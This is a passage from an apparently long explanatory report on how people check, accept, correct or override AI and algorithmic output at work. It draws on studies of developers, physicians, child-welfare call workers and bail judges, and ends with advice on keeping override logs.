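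Huang and colleagues also show how to fit their model to data on clinicians reading chest X-rays. For one clinician, AI assistance cut the average time per case by about a third, while the share of cases with every diagnosis right fell from 44.7% to 39.5%. The pattern resembles over-trust, but the drop was only two cases out of 38. The exercise also illustrates the method without testing the theory.

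Paying for accurate results becomes less effective as AI improves. A bonus for each correct file rewards checking only when the AI was wrong, because the worker earns it on the other files without checking. If errors become ten times rarer, the bonus has to be about ten times larger to reward the same effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any given level of checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

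An organisation can instead reward the checking itself. In the model by Huang and colleagues, this leads more workers to check what they delegate. Real checking is hard to observe, though, since a log can show that a caseworker opened the payslips but not that they compared the figures. A manager should be concerned if checking time falls after an upgrade that nobody has audited, or if staff spend as long on a small adjustment as on a decision to stop someone's benefits.

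### The break-even cost of an error

Lijo also proposes a measure that does not depend on the checking model. The *break-even defect cost* is the price of an escaped error at which an AI tool stops being worthwhile:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes (18/0.03) to fix on average. The calculation requires a blind audit of finished work both with and without the tool.

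*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment with consultants. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, those given the model worked 25.1% faster on average and produced better work. The researchers also chose a business problem that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Lijo used the published results for that problem to calculate the break-even costs.

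| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 min | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 min | 70.6% | about 49 min |
| GPT-4 with an overview of prompting | 26.2 min | 60.0% | about 47 min |

GPT-4 was therefore worth using on this problem only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes. That is unlikely for most advice a client has already acted on. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), using GPT-4 also made the recommendations seem better, so a manager who judged them by their polish would have been misled.

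The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, but they may also have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment harmed no client. Lijo notes that the reason cannot be determined from the published data. The group that received prompting advice had the most wrong answers, which suggests that teaching people to use a tool does not necessarily teach them to check it. Newer models may well solve this particular problem. The 48-minute figure applies to one task and one old model, but the same calculation works for any tool.

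### METR's developer studies

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

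Checking and repair were part of the reason. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Becker and colleagues also point to the size and complexity of the code and to the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, which left the AI less to contribute.

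Lijo re-analysed the data and found that total hours rose by 24%, while the 19% figure describes a typical task. After a colleague's review, developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on fixes when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they could not, although that difference could be due to chance. Despite the average increase in time, the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

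The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. In a February update with data from late 2025 (METR, 2026), developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason.

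The gap between belief and measurement still matters because most estimates of time saved are self-reported. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates for the increase in the value of their work, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

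### What rework costs

The time needed to repair bad output can determine whether AI saves much time. Lijo shows this with the 2025 GPT-5 results from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. An expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's work 39% of the time. If the expert has to redo the other 61% of drafts from scratch, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If repairs take no time, it is 3.6 times as fast. A better model would bring the speedup closer to 3.6, but could not raise it much further unless reviewing also became faster.

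The best-known survey estimate comes from Workday, a company that sells AI-enabled software for human resources and finance. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, summarised the study in January 2026. Workday surveyed 3,200 leaders and employees and concluded that correcting AI output cancels out about 37% of the time AI saves. Only 14% of employees consistently saw a net benefit.

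If the figures are right, the average user still keeps more than six of those ten hours. But people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. If the true saving were five hours and the corrections still took 3.7, only 1.3 hours would remain. The estimate also leaves out the later consequences of errors that nobody corrected. An office could lower its rework figure by checking less, so it should report rework alongside an audited rate of missed errors.

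Some rework falls on people who never used the AI. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking. SHRM cites a survey of 1,150 US employees, reported in *Harvard Business Review*, in which 41% recalled receiving workslop and more than half admitted sending it. A tenth of respondents rated half or more of the AI output they passed on as poor. The survey illustrates why senders may check too little, since they save time when their colleagues fix the work. It does not measure the hours lost.

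Software logs avoid the problem of self-reported time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. The data have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of this growth AI caused, but they suggest that a team should count its reviewers' hours before crediting AI with saving its developers time.

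## Noticing that an output is wrong

Workers can spend time reviewing an AI system's output and still miss its errors. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in which the researchers had planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). They were about equally bad at spotting false statements and omissions.

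### How 36 programmers checked an AI agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 study from the National University of Singapore and MIT, shows where such checks fail. The researchers began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. One had checked a system's work at first, then stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Another said they hardly looked at what a coding agent did unless the result didn't work. A long exchange could also be thoughtless if the user only answered "yes" or "no" and asked the system to fix whatever had broken.

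The researchers then gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with an AI agent that wrote code straight into the file. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. In the other two it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before moving on, so they could not overlook a visible failure. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

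Participants noticed about 45% of the silent defects and resolved 39%. The table shows what happened in the 71 cases with a usable result.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
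| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

In one task, an AI agent had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error, nor did testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero. Asking the agent to "check" its code meant that the same system that had made the mistake also chose the test.

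Nine of 12 people resolved the refund defect, but only one of 12 resolved a defect that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking. The 39% average therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high in unresolved cases as in resolved ones.

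More experienced programmers resolved more of the silent defects. The six beginners resolved 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so an organisation's heaviest AI users may not be its best reviewers.

Expertise only partly protects people from accepting wrong outputs, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment, planted wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

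### How long a warning lasts

A visible failure might make people check the next output more carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11.

The 11 cases came from only six people, and two more successes among them would have tripled the rate to 27%. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but a broader comparison found no effect. Participants resolved 39% of silent defects before they encountered a visible failure and 40% afterwards. The result justifies a larger experiment but is too weak for a manager to base a checking schedule on.

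Other research suggests that people become less vigilant after an AI has performed well. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. After a round in which the AI was always right and participants received feedback on their answers, they relied on the AI more and made more errors when it was wrong.

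Feedback on missed errors may help people catch later ones. The programmers saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the last three, and their resolution rate rose from 28% to 51%, though their confidence hardly changed. They didn't add their own checks more often than before, but they aimed them better and understood the results better. The improvement could also have come from practice or suspicion, since one participant concluded that the questions might contain a trap.

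### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

A more accurate AI system can still reduce the total number of missed errors, even as reviewers become more likely to miss each remaining one. At those rates, 1,000 images would produce 35 misses in the first case and 3 in the second.

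Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell a target from everything else (d′) from how much evidence the person needs before reporting one (c). With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution:

share of targets found = Φ(d′/2 − c)

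share of false alarms = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

A hypothetical reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 finds 84% of errors and wrongly flags 16% of sound files. If errors become rare and c rises to 0.7, the reviewer finds only 62% of errors and wrongly flags 4% of sound files. The reviewer can recognise errors as well as before but now needs stronger evidence to flag a file.

This pattern appears in real data. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The true increase may be smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest effects. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. If the same happens with AI output, teaching staff what errors look like will only partly help, because they also need to expect errors.

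People can miss rare targets even when they don't hurry. In *No stone unturned*, participants turned virtual cubes to look for a letter T on one side. They missed more targets when 10% of trials contained one than when 50% did, but spent no less time searching the trials without a target. People can also stop searching too soon after finding one fault, which *Satisfaction of search* links to missed second targets. For example, a caseworker who corrects a misspelt name may feel that the file is now correct and overlook an error in the income.

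All these experiments used visual searches. A caseworker has to compare meanings and may not know what form the error will take, so the percentages do not apply to office work, though the direction of the effect probably does.

A direct test would vary how often an AI system is wrong and measure the share of its errors that people catch. Recent experiments have come close. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) varied how often an AI missed people near trains, but measured how participants rated the AI. Lijo varied the error rate given to AI reviewers, which provides little evidence about human attention.

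In a face-matching experiment with 94 people, Kokje and colleagues kept the AI's real accuracy at about 93% but told participants it was 95%, 70% or unknown. With a stated accuracy of 95%, the odds of a correct answer were about seven times lower when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Some of that gap may be because the faces the AI got wrong were also hard for people. The gap was smaller when the stated accuracy was 70% or unknown, which suggests that advertising a high accuracy makes staff less likely to question a wrong output. Kokje and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Carragher and Hancock compared two AI systems whose real accuracy differed greatly. People relied more on the more accurate system, even without being told which it was, and did significantly worse when its advice was wrong.

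### Signs that reviewers are missing errors

A manager should suspect a problem if:

- applicants, customers or other departments keep finding errors in work that has passed review;
- reviewers correct spelling and format but almost never report that something is missing;
- the record shows the same test for every file, whatever the file contains;
- corrections rise after a well-known failure and then fade, while blind audits find as many errors as before;
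- reviewers are just as confident about files that an audit later finds wrong as about the rest.

Activity logs are a poor substitute for an audit. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants went beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 silent-defect cases, so a log of who "did additional checks" would have shown 92% compliance. However, they resolved the defect in only 39% of the cases. The amount of typing and mouse movement did not distinguish the defects they resolved from those they missed. Participants spent a larger share of the time without typing when they resolved a defect (62% against 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking, which could look the same in an ordinary log as being away from the desk.

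The researchers also tracked participants' gaze with smart glasses and their heart and breathing with a watch. None of these measures reliably predicted when someone was about to miss a defect. Time was more informative. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed, but the longer figure includes time spent fixing the code. Managers who set a minimum time per file may therefore slow approvals without helping reviewers catch more defects.

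Self-reports have a narrower use, for comparing how thoroughly the same person checked on different occasions. People who said they had checked more thoroughly than they usually did were more likely to have caught the defect. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness, on average, almost a full point higher out of five for the one they resolved. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough. People who generally rated themselves as thorough did not reliably spend more time or run more tests, so a staff survey on attentiveness will not identify the careful reviewers. But if a caseworker says that today's files got less attention than usual, that is worth following up.

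### Measures that help people notice

One option is to have people form their own answer before they see the AI's. A reason to do this is that, on questions where the AI had low confidence, people who saw its output adopted wrong answers more often than not (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026). But delaying the advice may not improve results overall. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared advice shown at once with advice that 80 participants could request after looking at the faces. Participants requested it in 27% of trials, and overall accuracy was about the same either way. With advice on request, people did slightly worse when the AI was right, and their apparent improvement when it was wrong could have been due to chance. However, the experiment did not require them to commit to an answer before asking.

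Asking for an independent answer means that both the person and the AI do the task, which can use up the time the AI saves. An office can limit the extra work by asking for an independent answer only on the point that matters most. For example, a caseworker could enter the monthly income from the payslips before the software shows the AI's figure and highlights any difference.

Task-specific tests have more direct support. The programmers fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 cases where they tested a risk specific to the task, and in only 2 of the other 31. Better programmers may have chosen better tests, so giving everyone a good test might not work as well. Still, the result suggests replacing "check the recommendation" with questions such as "Is there a payslip for every month?" and "Do the hours vary?" Someone has to write these questions and revise them when new kinds of error appear, and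 a reviewer who trusts the list may stop looking for other errors.

Turning a general question into specific ones also helps AI reviewers. Fox and colleagues tested AI models that compared medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. Given a flawed note and a clean copy, eight designs identified the flawed one 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered content. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Given a single note, the more sensitive version of this method flagged 37% of notes with an omission and 6% of clean ones. It still missed most omissions, but the physicians in the Biro study did no better on a different task.

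Several AI reviewers together can find many more errors than one alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is unknown how long people would need to sort through the combined reports.

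Showing the source next to the output lets people compare the two. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bedi and colleagues in which clinicians with the source document beside them found about half of the omissions. That is more than the quarter to a third in the Biro study, but the tasks differed too much to attribute the difference to the source document. The source also has to reveal the fault, as the highlighted maze routes did in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. A citation that looks authoritative can instead reassure people that a wrong answer is right.

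More information about how an AI agent worked may not help people notice errors either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reading a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, so an organisation that judged the display only by user satisfaction would have missed this.

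Planting known errors can counter the expectation that nothing is wrong. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 trials with feedback increased the workload by a fifth but helped the students find more of the real targets. Half of the added trials contained a T for one group, and all of them did for the other. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. An office that plants only misspelt names should therefore not expect its staff to spot more missing payslips. Simpler remedies have a poor record. A forced delay before answering did not remove the tendency to miss rare targets, and studies disagree about whether a second reader does.

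Warning people that an AI system may make errors takes almost no effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been warned about possible errors later reported noticing some, compared with 82% of those who had not. But it is much easier to report noticing some errors than to catch a particular error, so a warning is best treated as a minimum precaution.

When an AI system produces less output, people have more time to check it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed how 75 health professionals in New York used AI-drafted replies to patients. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, and staff used only 19.4% of the drafts. The study did not test whether fewer drafts would help staff catch more errors, but drafts for messages that nobody answers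 add reading without any benefit. Predicting which messages need a reply is difficult, and if a filter wrongly withholds a draft, someone has to write the answer from scratch.

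## Accepting, correcting or overriding the output

A caseworker who suspects that a recommendation is wrong can sign it anyway, correct the income figure they think the system misread and have it recalculate, or set the recommendation aside and decide the case from the payslips. The last two are both overrides, and either can be a mistake if the system was right and the caseworker misread the payslip.

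### Two rates that describe the choice

The share of outputs that people accept reveals little about how well they choose. As Raees and Papangelis point out, someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will perform well without having judged anything. The informative cases are those where the person and the system disagree and one of them is right. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues set out two rates for these cases:

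relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the AI's answer ÷ times the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept their own answer ÷ times the person was right and the AI was wrong

A perfect decision-maker would score 100% on both rates. Someone who accepts every output scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never changes their mind scores the reverse. Calculating either rate requires knowing the person's answer before they saw the output, which few workplaces collect.

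### How physicians used an AI's answers and citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates among 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw the answer from CORA, an AI assistant that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

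Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table groups the decisions by who was right at the start. The last two rows are derived from the published totals.

| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 (relative AI reliance 64.3%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 (relative self-reliance 64.6%) |
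| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

Physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one 23 times, including 17 times in the 48 cases in which CORA was wrong. In the other six reversals, CORA was right, so the physician must have abandoned an answer that CORA had also chosen. Neither reliance rate counts these six, so an organisation that tracks only those rates would miss about a quarter of the harmful reversals in this study.

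Although the two rates are almost equal, the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer, since CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). In the 219 disagreements where one side was right, CORA was right 78% of the time, and the physicians ended up with the right answer 64% of the time. Judged on accuracy alone, they kept their own answers too often. A clinic could still have good reasons not to tell its staff to accept everything, since a physician who has examined a patient knows things that a multiple-choice question leaves out.

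Citations made a large difference to what physicians did. Relative AI reliance was 76.9% (93 of 121 cases) when physicians judged that at least one passage supported CORA's answer, and 34.0% (17 of 50) when they saw no support. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own right answer (relative self-reliance) in 92.0% of cases (23 of 25) if they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 34.8% (8 of 23) if they thought a passage supported it.

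Giving weight to the citations was reasonable. CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the physicians rating a question saw a supporting passage, and 65.8% when they did not. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. Reviewers should therefore look for the sentence that proves the specific claim, which takes longer than checking that the source is on topic.

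The study cannot show that citations caused the harmful reversals, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomise citation support and no group saw CORA's answers without citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the answer, so someone already inclined to switch may have rated them more generously. Physicians may also have felt least sure on the questions where a wrong answer looked well supported. The 34.8% figure is based on only 23 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues cite some causal evidence on attitudes, from an experiment in which citations raised people's stated trust in AI answers even when the citations were chosen at random.

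The physicians in this study had to rate every passage and saw the relevant sentences highlighted, so workers who use such a system every day may scrutinise its citations less than the physicians did.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, staff received wrong output from a statistical tool while handling real cases. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, the tool helped them by giving most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. If the tool put a child at very high risk of removal from home, it also flagged the case, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

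Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been wrongly returning zero, as if a family had no history of the kind in question. Most scores were still correct or close to it, but some were far too low or too high, and some flags appeared or disappeared by mistake. Staff saw only the score, not the figures behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores to see how staff had treated the wrong ones.

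Staff used their own judgement as well as the scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but around 30% of the others. These investigations seemed justified, as more than half of the underestimated cases that staff investigated later received services, compared with 15% of the rest. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

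De-Arteaga and colleagues were more cautious in a 2022 re-analysis. The fault did not affect cases at random, so the underestimated cases may have been more serious in ways that a worker could hear on the telephone. Staff may have responded to the call without noticing that the score was wrong. The re-analysis accounted for the season, the worker and the type of allegation, and still found that the odds of staff investigating a case were about 1.7 times as high when its displayed score was too low.

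The evidence on mistaken flags is weaker because there were only 41, and a gap between 57% and 66% could easily be chance in a group that small. The re-analysis found hints that staff investigated wrongly flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag, and that those investigations were less likely to lead to services. If the pattern is real, staff resisted some mistaken flags but went along with others. Requiring a supervisor's approval makes overrides more work, including correct ones.

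De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff coped so well. Staff had heard the call themselves, and they had both the access and the time to check the county's records, which still held the correct information. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. The tool did not explain its output. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the records.

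The study used data up to the end of 2017, and its favourable conditions may not last in any organisation. Staff who join after a system arrives may never practise deciding without it. In the benefits office, a caseworker can correct the £7,240 figure only if they have the payslips. A new caseworker who has only ever checked the system's sums may not know how irregular hours affect monthly income.

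### Overrides that make decisions worse

In other workplaces, people have made poor use of the freedom to override an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. A simple points-based algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by NBER, the US economics research body that issued the paper.

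Bail is a useful test because the law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, which the study calls misconduct. A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct, so Angelova and colleagues separated leniency from poor prediction by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

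On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random.

These figures depend on an estimate of what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so the researchers used the results of more lenient judges to estimate the risk among people whom stricter judges detained. Without that step, the data would be consistent with any share of underperforming judges from 0% to 98%. Several other estimation methods gave similar results. The number of judges was also small. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, gives it as 62, so the successful tenth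 was about six people.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

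Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who often overrode a hiring recommendation made worse hires. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh. People may therefore accept errors in one direction more readily than errors in the other.

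People may also accept a recommendation because it protects them from blame. The economist Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. This fits the idea that judges expect less blame for a mistaken decision if an algorithm recommended it.

But discretion does not always make decisions worse. *Better Together?* reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases in US child protection. Teams of about five workers could consult a risk score for some families but not others, and were free to ignore it. Later hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower where the score was available, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or simply investigate more of the children with high scores. The law ruled out a trial in which the algorithm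 decided alone, so the researchers estimated how it would have performed and concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports similar results from a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a score, they directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Both trials show that a score can help people who still make the final decision. Neither trial randomised whether staff could override the score, so they provide less direct evidence on overrides.

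Unlike in bail, the tool used in child protection measured only part of what mattered. It predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, but the teams had to decide whether an investigation would do any good. A worker can have a sound reason to depart from an accurate score if it predicts something other than what they need to know.

### What happens on average when people and AI decide together

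Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Berger and colleagues later re-examined those papers. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

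People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did 0.23 worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose between fixed options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 better than the stronger of the two alone, although that gain could be due to chance.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own.

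One of the experiments used the same design for different tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust their own answer. Like the hotel-review group, the physicians did better with the AI than alone, but worse than the AI alone. They scored 70.8% alone and 82.6% with CORA, which scored 87.5%.

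Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included a score for the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

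AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. Using the better of two scores as the benchmark may also exaggerate the shortfall, because the higher score may be partly luck. But the main pattern is the same in both analyses, even though they used different studies and different kinds of AI.

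The 2024 analysis found that showing people an explanation made no significant difference, but in its update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The studies may also have differed in other ways. Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results from attempts to improve appropriate reliance, with seven studies reporting a positive effect, five a negative effect and six no clear effect.

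Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising than having a person review everything. In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The comparison was not randomised, but it is consistent with the earlier results. If the benefits system adds up regular wages more reliably than caseworkers do, the office could leave those sums to the system and have caseworkers check whether a payslip is missing or a job has ended.

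This choice becomes more pressing as AI improves. When systems outperform people on more tasks, they will be right in a larger share of disagreements, and a general instruction to "use your judgement" will produce more harmful overrides. That overall share is a poor guide when a worker knows something the system does not. A caseworker, for example, can telephone the employer, whereas people in an experiment like the one on hotel reviews judge the same text as the AI.

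### When an override is likely to help

An override is worthwhile if the chance that the system is wrong is high enough to justify the cost of being mistaken:

override if chance the system is wrong > cost of a wrong override ÷ (cost of a wrong override + cost of a wrong acceptance)

Suppose a wrongful refusal takes 600 minutes to correct and a wrongful approval takes 200. If the system recommends refusal, the caseworker should approve the claim whenever there is more than a 25% chance that the applicant is eligible (200/800). If the system recommends approval, the caseworker should refuse only if there is more than a 75% chance that the applicant is ineligible (600/800). An office can therefore ask for more evidence to override a recommended approval than to override a recommended refusal.

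Estimating the chance that the system is wrong is harder. The best sign of an error is a specific fact that the system lacked or got wrong. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues for letting judges override a rule when the data contain errors or the case is unusual. For example, knowing that an applicant's March payslip is missing because she changed jobs is a good reason to override the output, while a sense that her income looks high is only a reason to check the payslips.

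Extra information helps only if it is relevant. The worse bail judges gave too much weight to details that barely predicted misconduct, such as an address in another state. An organisation can test this by grouping its staff's past overrides by reason and checking how each group turned out. If overrides that cite a gap in someone's work history are usually wrong, caseworkers should stop relying on such gaps.

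Workers need time to look at evidence beyond the output. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance. A system can also free up that time. The teams in *Better Together?* had only minutes per family, yet the score helped most in complex cases. This may be because it summarised the family's history, so the teams could concentrate on the new allegation.

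A worker's view is more valuable if they formed it independently. The hotline staff had learned to assess a case without a score, and they need practice to keep that skill. An office could have each caseworker decide a few files a week without seeing the recommendation, which would also provide the "before" answers needed to calculate the two reliance rates.

Most workers get little feedback on their overrides, and what they get is one-sided. A judge hears about a released defendant who commits a crime but never learns that a detained one would have caused no trouble. In the benefits office, an applicant who was wrongly refused may appeal or give up. Caseworkers who saw only the appeals would overestimate how often their refusals were right. Fair feedback requires a blind audit of a random sample of overridden files. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* caught more defects after seeing their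 earlier results, but none of the field studies tested whether feedback improves overrides.

### What an override log should record

A useful log lets someone reconstruct what the worker knew at the time and find out later who was right.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The output exactly as the worker saw it, with the date and the system version | Neither Allegheny County nor the researchers could reproduce the faulty scores, so they could study only those on record |
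| The inputs the system used | A zero or an odd figure can reveal a fault in the data |
| The worker's own answer, if they gave one first | Without it, nobody can calculate the two reliance rates |
| What the worker changed | Correcting one figure points to a different problem from rejecting the whole decision |
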